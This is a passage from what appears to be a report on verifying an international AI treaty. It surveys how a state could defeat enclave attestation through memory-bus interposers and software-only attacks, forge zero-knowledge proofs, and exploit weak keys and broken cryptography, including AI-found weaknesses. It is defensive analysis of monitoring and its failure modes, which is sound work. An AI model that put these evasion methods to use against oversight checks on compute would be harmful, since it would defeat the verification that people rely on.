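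DDR5 is the newer type of memory, so the last two attacks affect more recent servers.

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, an attack that used equipment costing $10, according to SecurityWeek. BadRAM let an attacker with brief access to the memory modules make two addresses lead to the same place, which bypassed the access rules. Firmware now checks for such duplicates when the server starts. Battering RAM's interposer passes that check by behaving normally at first. The attacker later flips a switch, and the interposer begins redirecting memory requests, its designers told The Hacker News. KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works, warned that someone with access to the motherboard could do this without leaving a trace.

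WireTap records encrypted traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer made from second-hand electronics. The researchers slowed the memory bus so that old equipment could keep up. They extracted the key in 45 minutes or less, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

TEE.fail applied the same method to DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and enclave users often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could mount a physical attack. Chuang and colleagues used outdated measuring equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

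They then attacked services already in use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, uses TDX to keep pending transactions private. A dishonest operator could have traded ahead of its users without detection. Another network, Secret, shared one master key among all its machines, so breaking into one enclave exposed the whole network's confidential data.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers did not take a key from an Nvidia chip. A customer who rents a protected AI chip needs two linked reports, one about the AI chip and one about the processor that controls it. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running an AI workload with no protection. This may be their most worrying result for a treaty on AI,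 because a weakness in one company's processor disabled a check on another company's AI chip.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploit the missing freshness directly. They built a board that makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor, so the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier interposer attacks had only read data from such systems.

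Each TDX virtual machine has a table that determines which parts of memory it can reach. Trusted firmware blanks the table before use. If the write that blanks it is discarded, the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared earlier, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any part of the server's memory, including the record of which software the virtual machine started with. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced that record with the record of an approved program, and TDX then signed a report containing the false record, without the attestation key ever leaving the processor.

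They could also switch another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode and copy its memory, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt. Intel's optional integrity check stops this attack, but not the forged report.

The $159 price covers only parts, not assembly or the research behind the design, which a first attacker would have to pay for. But the team has published the circuit diagrams and software, so later attackers can skip most of that work.

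### Attacks on AMD through software alone

A server's owner can sometimes defeat an enclave without opening the server. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting that affects all five generations of AMD's Zen processors, including fully patched processors from the newest generation they tested. Two programs often share a processor core, and the hypervisor can change the setting from one side to shift the other program's stack pointer. The processor uses this number to find the program's working data and the place to continue from after finishing a task.

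StackWarp makes the protected program execute incorrectly, without the attacker needing to see decrypted memory. Zhang and colleagues used it to recover a private key, log in without the password and gain administrator rights. SecurityWeek considers such an attack unlikely in practice because it normally requires a rogue employee of the cloud company or an intruder with control of the server, but under a treaty the Prover controls the server from the start.

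A group at ETH Zurich found a different weakness in AMD's design. SEV-SNP depends on a separate security processor on the chip, which keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and signs the attestations. The untrusted host can change some of the settings for the internal connections between the main processor, the security processor and the memory.

The group disclosed Fabricked in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it silently exposes protected memory and allows forged attestations. In *Staleus* (2026), Schlüter and Shinde changed a setting so that the security processor used outdated memory while the rest of the chip used newer values. The attack worked every time and again broke the enclave's freshness, this time without an interposer.

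The group's Mior attack, which became public in November 2026, diverts the security processor's messages to a graphics card the attacker controls. The card returns the expected values, so the server starts without an error even though part of the ownership table is blank. The Hacker News reports that the team could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestations then described the harmless software.

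*Mior* (2026) calls this a software-only attack, but the attacker also needs a plug-in device and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the program that starts the server. The owner of an AI data centre would control both and have plenty of graphics cards, which can serve as the device. The evidence comes from a single processor model, and the team only presumes that two older generations are vulnerable. AMD has begun issuing fixes.

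These attacks are harder for a manufacturer to dismiss than attacks that use interposers. AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and the BIOS as hostile, and AMD accepted that Staleus was in scope.

### A genuine report about the wrong machine

A Verifier can be deceived about which computer it is dealing with even when every signature is genuine and every chip is working properly. TLS encrypts ordinary web connections, and attested TLS adds an attestation so that a client can check it has reached an enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker can divert such a connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one.

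The weakness arises because the attestation identifies the software but not the server's location. Sardar's team tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. In a treaty, a Verifier might send a confidential test for dangerous abilities to what appeared to be the agreed enclave. If the test arrived at a machine the Prover could read, the Prover could prepare its model to pass.

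SGX also cannot show how many copies of an enclave are running. The owner can start several from the same program, all with the same identity and able to open the same stored files. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit this way. With some databases, for instance, the owner could run two copies and show different contents to different users. Three of the 14 already used counters to prevent the owner from restoring old files, but the counters did not help against copies.

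If an enclave keeps a running total of the computation a Prover has used, the Prover might run two copies of the enclave and send half the work to each. Both totals would carry valid attestations, but each would be too low. The Prover might also lower the total by restoring an older saved copy of it, since SGX doesn't guarantee that data on disk is current. A designer who anticipated these attacks could prevent them, but usually by having a trusted third party keep count, and rival states would find it hard to agree on that third party.

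### The dispute over physical access

AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the researchers' interposers worked, and Intel acknowledges in its notice on TEE.fail that an observer can build a dictionary from encrypted memory. Both companies still hold that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

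They have a reasonable engineering argument. A processor can't easily protect wires and modules outside itself, and checking freshness across a terabyte of memory would slow down every customer's work to stop an attack that few of them will face. Enclaves are still useful against malicious software and against curious administrators, who usually don't attach their own hardware to the machine.

The vendors' advertising has been less careful. Intel's white paper on TDX promised protection from "many hardware-based attacks" and said that customers would not have to trust the cloud platform's operators. A customer could easily conclude that this protection covered an attack by a technician with a $159 board. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that the attacker needs only brief, one-time physical access, which dishonest staff, tampering during delivery or a government order could provide.

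A Prover that owns the building already has physical access to the machines. The form of DDRop that works despite Intel's optional protection is also the one most useful to a Prover cheating on a treaty. It falsifies the report of a virtual machine that the attacker started. In a commercial cloud, the attacker would still have to persuade a customer to use that machine, but under a treaty the Prover starts all the machines.

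A Verifier can make cheating more laborious by keeping a register of every declared processor, so that a Prover cannot use a single stolen key to report for a whole data centre. Extracting 10,000 keys at 45 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or about a month for ten teams working around the clock. That would inconvenience a state but hardly deter it. Fitting a DDRop board to each of 10,000 servers would cost about $1.6 million in parts, plus labour.

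Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors in places known to be physically secure, and some cryptocurrency services have begun to do so. This makes sense for a customer who trusts a large cloud company's buildings. Under a treaty, however, the servers are in the Prover's own data centre, so proof of a server's location gives the Verifier no reason to think that nobody has opened it.

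The Verifier would need guards or cameras that it trusts, or the kind of enclosure that FlexHEG's designers propose, with the memory modules inside as well. An enclosure would keep interposers away from the memory bus, but it would not stop StackWarp or Staleus, which need no access to the electronics. To counter those attacks, the Verifier can demand the latest security updates and check for them in the attestation, which includes the processor's patch level, but the updates cover only reported flaws.

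## The case for cryptography, and attacks on its mathematics

A Verifier that uses zero-knowledge proofs relies on a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in any realistic amount of time. It does not have to guard the Prover's servers or trust whoever made the chips. The problem is public, so American and Chinese mathematicians can attack it separately, and each government can listen to its own experts.

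Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) made this case for AI in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. Developers want to keep their models and data secret, outsiders want to check them, and an auditor both sides accept is hard to find. Under their protocol, ZkAudit, the developer publishes commitments to the training data and the finished weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Outsiders can then ask, for example, whether the data includes a copyrighted work, and the developer proves that its answer is correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The newer systems that Xia and colleagues survey handle language models with billions of parameters.

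Standard algorithms have also held up under long public scrutiny. RSA, an encryption and signature method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, dates from 1977. Cryptographers proposed elliptic curves, which allow much shorter keys, in 1985. The US standards agency NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and the best published attack on its full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key. Breaking any of the three could have made someone's career, yet for decades nobody published a practical attack on well-chosen keys, which is a much better record than enclaves have.

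Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. No such machine exists yet, but in 2024 NIST published post-quantum replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

### What a security proof establishes

Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could defeat a scheme could also solve a named hard problem, rather than proving outright that the scheme is secure. The commitments that fix a model's weights are a short example.

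One common kind uses two public elements, $g$ and $h$, of a mathematical group with a prime number $q$ of elements. Some number $x$ satisfies $h = g^x$, but finding it is the discrete logarithm problem, which mathematicians believe to be infeasible in a well-chosen group. Elliptic curves supply such groups. To commit to a number $m$, the Prover picks a random $r$ and publishes

$$C = g^m h^r.$$

Now suppose the Prover could later pass off the same $C$ as a commitment to a different number $m'$, using some other $r'$. Then $g^m h^r = g^{m'} h^{r'}$, and replacing $h$ with $g^x$ gives

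$$x = \frac{m - m'}{r' - r} \bmod q.$$

A Prover that can swap one model for another has therefore solved the discrete logarithm problem. This covers methods of swapping that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a hardware certificate covers only the attacks that a laboratory tried. (Whoever generates $h$ by choosing $x$ first can cheat at will, so both sides need to see where $h$ came from.)

The guarantee still has three weak points. The problem assumed to be hard may turn out to be easy. The proof may rest on a simplified model that leaves out something an attacker can use, as with the TPMs in an earlier section, where the attacker could also measure how long each signature took. Or the Prover may prove a true statement that doesn't establish compliance with the treaty.

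### A valid proof of a false statement

In the sumcheck method, the Verifier sends random numbers that the Prover cannot predict. Exchanging these messages is inconvenient and convinces only the Verifier who took part, so most practical systems use a shortcut that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The Prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the Verifier's next random number. The Prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

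The usual security proof for this shortcut models the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a fresh random number for every new input. A real hash function is a short public program. Theorists had known for years that this difference could make a scheme insecure despite its proof, but their only examples were schemes they had designed to fail.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, instead attacked a standard system based on the GKR protocol, which applies sumcheck to a computation layer by layer. GKR compares the claimed output with the true output at one randomly chosen point. Two different outputs can agree at a few points, but a truly random choice will almost certainly miss them. However, a dishonest Prover can write a program that computes the hash function used to choose the point. The program can then shape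 its output to match the false claim at that point.

The attack works whichever hash function the designers choose. For any program and any desired answer, Khovratovich and colleagues can construct a second program that behaves identically, along with a proof that it gives that answer, which will be accepted even if the answer is wrong. A Verifier would therefore have to examine how the program is written as well as what it computes.

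In a treaty, the Prover would usually write the program for its own model, which gives it the freedom this attack needs. The Verifier could insist on a fixed template, or allow only programs too shallow to compute the hash. It could also go back to sending its own random numbers, which removes the problem, but then a third country could no longer check the proof afterwards.

### A true proof of the wrong statement

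Suppose a treaty limits the computation a state may use to train one model. The Prover commits to some starting weights and proves that a small, permitted training run turned them into the final model. Every step of the proof can be correct even if the starting weights came from six months of secret training. The Verifier can prevent this by requiring the starting weights to be generated from a public random number, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the problem.

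Copyright checks have a similar problem. A developer who changes one word of a file before training on it can truthfully prove that the original file is not in the training data. Progress in mathematics will not fix this, because the proof system is working as intended. The drafters have to turn "did you train on this book?" into an equation, and a Prover will look for whatever the equation leaves out.

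### Slow declines and a sudden collapse

Hash functions usually weaken over many years. Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and by 1996 cryptographers had found a flaw in its core. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. In 2008 another team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

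The successor, SHA-1, took longer to break. Wang's group showed in 2005 that finding a collision would take much less work than the designers intended. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017, so users had twelve years to switch.

Collisions matter for any scheme that identifies an approved program by its hash. A Prover can write both files, so it could submit a harmless program for approval and run a different one with the same hash. For an outsider, matching somebody else's file is much harder than finding a collision, and remains impractical even for MD5.

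SIKE, a compact post-quantum scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, was broken without such warning. Cryptographers had studied the underlying method since 2011, and in July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of its competition. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE had to reveal some extra information to work, and the attack exploited it using a theorem from 1997 that nobody had connected to the scheme before.

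Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. They paired it with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### Attacks by AI models on HAWK and AES

By mid-2026 an AI model had also made such a connection. HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review in another NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

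HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such a symmetry in HAWK, which nobody had deployed. This reduced the expected work of attacking HAWK-256, a small version, from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

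The second result concerns AES, which scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is unaffected, and even the seven-round attack still requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

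The same model has made quicker progress on less-studied algorithms. Anthropic reports that the model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The previous best attack on 13 rounds needed $2^{86}$ steps. The model also improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, by less than a factor of ten.

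Some of these results took longer to check than to find. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES attack needs far too much computation to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the argument was right.

### Lattices and the limits of asymptotic results

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use lattices, and the lattices' repeating algebraic structure makes the schemes faster. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), several of whose members had seen the work two weeks earlier, gave its view in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If $n$ is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the algorithm's running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which eventually grows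 far more slowly than an exponential.

The two standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they never reach the sizes at which the new method does better. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that organisations using the standards do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.

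CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm, but nobody knows whether it will then work at practical sizes. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the special structure, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence in favour of those lattices.

A hardness assumption can be false without any real computation becoming easier. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

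### The December disclosure

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign ones, told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

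The announcement caused confusion because it came two days after the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the two. On December 3, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic settled part of the question in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's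 National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid after the NSA briefed the centre, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

The table gives the public position on December 6.

| Algorithm | Use | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Post-quantum standards | The labs say the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect them. The November attack is impractical. |
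| Elliptic curves | Secure websites, software signatures, cryptocurrencies | No official statement says they are weaker. Outside experts suspect the common 256-bit versions. |
| RSA | Secure websites, software signatures | No official statement says it is weaker. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. |
| AES | Encrypting stored and transmitted data | The best attacks on the full cipher are impractical. The labs have not mentioned it in connection with the December findings. |

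The warning probably does not concern AES, because the recommended remedy, post-quantum cryptography, mainly replaces methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that he had been briefed and that people should assume the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. It also quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

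Valsorda's conclusion is an inference from the official advice. The NSA told operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency's guidance does not describe any of them as broken. Valsorda also reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because nobody has announced the advances in quantum hardware that a quantum attack would need. The inference looks plausible, and the labs' plans suggest that the problem is serious. The labs had intended to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

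### Do only implementations fail?

Shamir, who co-invented RSA and the shortcut for proofs, observed that attackers typically bypass cryptography instead of penetrating it. Security engineers often turn this into a maxim that the mathematics is sound and only the implementations fail. The maxim describes past thefts well, since coding mistakes and stolen keys caused most of the damage. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the December weaknesses.

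Cryptography's track record now looks like a much weaker guide to the future. MD5 and SHA-1 were already exceptions, but cryptographers saw both declines coming. SIKE and HAWK were broken before anyone depended on them, as public competitions intend. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people already rely on, and decades of open study had missed them. The long record partly reflected how few people were able to look for weaknesses. Finding the HAWK attack cost less than many organisations pay for a security audit.

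The disclosure also damages the political argument for proofs. A hardness assumption puts two rivals on an equal footing only while both know the same attacks. The American government now knows of a weakness it has not published. If an American Prover offered China a proof relying on elliptic curves, Chinese experts could not tell whether the Prover was able to forge it. Under a treaty on AI, the Prover is a state that develops frontier AI, so it may also have the best codebreaking models.

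In the commitment scheme above, solving the discrete logarithm problem would let the Prover swap models, so the Verifier would lose its guarantee, but the random number $r$ would still hide the weights perfectly. Ordinary encryption would no longer keep messages secret, including past ones, because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, any recordings of the 2019 SIKE trial have lost both layers of protection.

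A Verifier can choose proofs that avoid elliptic curves, such as STARKs, which need only a hash function. Hash functions have much less algebraic structure for an attacker to exploit. CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and a treaty could similarly require two proofs of each claim, so that a cheating Prover would have to break both. That would roughly double the computation needed for proving, which is already large.

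## Flaws in widely used cryptographic software and keys

Attackers can bypass sound cryptography by exploiting programming mistakes and badly generated keys. Such flaws have appeared in libraries that much of the internet relied on and in chips with high security ratings.

### Debian's predictable keys

Many servers use OpenSSL, a free software library, to encrypt their connections. In September 2006 the maintainers of Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system, edited their copy of OpenSSL to stop warnings from a memory-checking tool. The edit disabled most of the library's random number generator.

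*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains how the edit weakened OpenSSL's keys. OpenSSL makes keys from a pool of unpredictable data, which programs refill with blocks of random bytes. After the edit, it mixed in the length of each block but ignored the contents. The main input that still varied was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program.

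Each key depended on the process ID, which had 32,768 possible values. It also depended on the type of computer and on how the library handled one particular file, which together made nine combinations. Debian machines could therefore produce only 9 × 32,768 = 294,912 different keys of any given length. An attacker could generate them all within days and then look up the private key that matched a server's public key.

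The weak keys looked like any others, and nobody announced the problem until Luciano Bello reported it in May 2008. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes noticing it nearly a year earlier and keeping quiet. Installing the corrected software did not repair keys the old version had already made. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start still were. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys, kept certifying weak ones.

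A fault like Debian's could ruin a treaty's spot checks. Suppose a Verifier picks 3,200 records at random from a data centre's traffic log, but its random number generator has only 32,768 possible starting points. The generator can then produce at most 32,768 different lists, which together cover at most 105 million records. In a log of a billion records, about nine in ten would never be picked. A Prover that knew about the fault could put all its false records among those, and the Verifier would have no chance of catching it while still calculating a 96% chance.

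### Heartbleed

OpenSSL's most famous flaw was an ordinary memory error. The library supports a "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to check that the other is still connected. The message includes its own length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

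OpenSSL released the code containing the Heartbleed flaw in March 2012. Neel Mehta, a Google employee, found the flaw two years later, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable when OpenSSL announced the flaw on April 7, 2014, including at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites. These sites did not need the heartbeat feature, which its designers had intended mainly for another kind of connection.

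Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before it was announced. The recordings are good evidence against mass scanning, but only for the months they cover, and they would probably not show a spy agency attacking a few chosen servers. The first attack they recorded came less than 22 hours after the announcement. Operators then had to replace both the software and any keys that might have leaked.

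### Keys that share a factor

An RSA public key contains a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Factoring one well-made $N$ is extremely hard, but two keys that share a prime are both easy to break.

Take 143 and 187. Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder:

$$187 = 1 \times 143 + 44, \qquad 143 = 3 \times 44 + 11, \qquad 44 = 4 \times 11.$$

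The last non-zero remainder, 11, divides both numbers, so 143 = 11 × 13 and 187 = 11 × 17. If the first key's public exponent is 7, its private exponent is 103, because 7 × 103 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120. The method takes microseconds even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues tried this on the whole internet. They collected keys from 12.8 million machines that accept encrypted web connections and 10.2 million that accept SSH, a protocol for remote login. With keys from an earlier survey, they had 11.2 million different values of $N$. Comparing every pair separately would have taken about 30 years. Instead, they multiplied all the values together and compared each one with the product of the rest, which took 1.3 hours on a rented computer and cost about $5.

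They obtained the private keys of 64,081 of the web machines, or 0.50%. They also obtained the private DSA keys of 105,728 SSH machines, because those machines had used the same temporary number $k$ for two signatures. DSA is an older relative of the ECDSA signature scheme. Two such signatures give two equations with two unknowns, so anyone can solve for both $k$ and the permanent key.

Nearly all the weak keys came from routers, firewalls and similar devices. Many of these devices create a key when they first start, before they have gathered any unpredictable data. Two identical routers can then choose the same first prime but, because of a small difference in timing, different second primes. One type of IBM management card was worse, because all 576 in the survey had built their keys from the same nine primes, which allow only 36 pairs.

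Heninger and colleagues identified vulnerable products from 54 manufacturers. Major websites were largely unaffected. Only two of the certificates whose keys they factored were signed by an authority that browsers trust, and both had expired. In *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, Hastings, Fried and Heninger report that several manufacturers issued warnings and that Linux's developers fixed a fault that had contributed to the problem. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports that, in yearly samples of 10 million keys, the number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to about 1,200 in 2021.

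Like routers, thousands of identical AI chips may start at once, without keyboard input to supply unpredictable timings. A manufacturer can avoid this lack of randomness by loading random data at the factory, but a rival state would then wonder whether anyone had kept a copy.

### ROCA, a flaw in certified chips

In 2017 researchers found that a key-generation library from Infineon, whose secure elements Roche later attacked through their electromagnetic emissions, gave its primes a hidden structure. The attack, called ROCA, needs only the public key. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime $p$ from the library had the form

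$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M),$$

where $M$ is a known number, the product of the first few dozen primes or more. Only $k$ and $a$ were random, and both were small. In a 512-bit key, each prime should have had about 256 bits of randomness but had 99.

The structure shows up in the remainders left by division. A large prime divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can leave 48 different remainders, but Infineon's primes leave only 12 of them, because the remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat after twelve steps. The public number $N$ is limited to the same 12. An ordinary key passes this test one time in four, but with the larger $M$ that Nemec and colleagues used, the chance of a false match is about 1 in $2^{154}$. Anyone can therefore pick out the weak keys among millions of public ones.

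To factor a key, the attacker guesses the structured part of one prime and uses an algorithm by Don Coppersmith to find the rest. Nemec and colleagues reduced the number of guesses by replacing $M$ with one of its smaller divisors. They estimated that, on rented computers at 2017 prices, factoring would cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,305 for a 2,048-bit key, and half that on average. They tested the method on randomly chosen 1,024-bit keys. They extrapolated the 2,048-bit figure and supported it with tests on keys they knew would break quickly.

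The library was in tens of millions of devices. Ten of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues examined had TPMs that made weak keys, and an attacker who factored the right key could forge the TPM's attestations. If a treaty relied on 10,000 chips with such keys, a Prover with its own computers could factor all the keys without touching a chip. This would take about $5 million of electricity and some 700,000 years of computation on a single processor core, or about eight months on a million cores.

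Infineon's library had passed FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certification, like the products discussed earlier. Its source code was secret, and Nemec and colleagues inferred the flaw from statistical patterns in a large number of keys. They criticise the certification system for rewarding designs that are hard for attackers to obtain, since secrecy also delays the discovery of mistakes. They think Infineon most likely chose the structure to generate keys faster, but outsiders can't distinguish such a shortcut from a deliberate weakness of the kind intelligence services have planted in other products. Estonia, where more than half of the citizens' identity-card keys in the team's sample were weak, blocked the affected cards and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

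### Which mistakes are most common

*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studied 269 flaws classed as cryptographic in CVE, a shared database of publicly known security flaws. Applications that misused cryptography accounted for 83% of them, and flaws in cryptographic libraries for 17%. In 79 cases the application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it. Another 42 applications did not properly check the certificate of the server they were connecting to. Only seven of the flaws were in the code for a basic algorithm such as AES.

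Heartbleed is not among the 269 because the database classed it as a memory error. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) instead counted every kind of flaw in eight libraries. The final version, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), covers more libraries and counts memory errors that made another flaw worse.

| Study | What it counted | Main shares |
|---|---|---|
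| Lazar and colleagues | 269 cryptographic flaws in all software, 2011 to 2014 | 83% misuse by applications, 17% in libraries |
| Blessing and colleagues, 2021 | 312 flaws of every kind in eight libraries, 2010 to 2020 | 37.2% memory safety, 27.2% cryptographic |
| Blessing and colleagues, 2024 | Flaws of every kind in all widely used libraries | 27.5% cryptographic, 19.4% side channels; memory safety a factor in 48.4% of flaws in C and C++ libraries |

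Misuse of cryptography is the main problem across software as a whole. Inside cryptographic libraries written in C and C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer, memory errors cause more trouble than cryptographic ones. Among the libraries with detailed enough records to measure this, the median flaw was exploitable for at least 4.18 years before a fix came out.

Other researchers found misuse in 87% to 96% of the Android apps that use cryptography. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) object in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that those studies had not examined how many of the findings were valid or serious. A treaty would need only a few applications, and both governments could have experts review them. That should remove many careless mistakes like those in Lazar's sample, but the experts may still miss some flaws.

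AI systems have begun to find such flaws. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. A few had been in the code since the 1990s, despite the attention the library received after Heartbleed. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found errors in several cryptographic libraries, including one in the Botan library that let an attacker bypass its certificate checks. Developers can correct these coding mistakes with an update, unlike the mathematical weaknesses that the labs disclosed in December.

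### Bugs in zero-knowledge systems

Zero-knowledge proof software is newer than OpenSSL, and far fewer people have examined it. Most experience with it comes from cryptocurrencies, where a forged proof can be worth a lot of money.

Zcash, launched in 2016, lets people make payments without revealing the amounts. Each payment carries a proof that the sender owns the coins and has not created new ones. The proofs depend on a set of public numbers that the project generated in a ceremony. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, realised that the published procedure for the ceremony produced some numbers that honest users did not need. An attacker could use them to get past one of the checks and create unlimited coins. The procedure's designers had adapted an earlier system without writing a full security proof for their version, and outside auditors had missed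 the mistake.

The company told only a few people about the flaw, took the ceremony's records offline and replaced the proof system in October 2018. It announced the flaw in February 2019 and said it had found no evidence of counterfeiting.

That evidence is hard to get because zero-knowledge proofs are designed to hide the data behind them. If a bug lets a dishonest prover produce false proofs, those proofs pass the check and hide the false data just as well as honest proofs hide real data, so reviewing the records later doesn't expose them.

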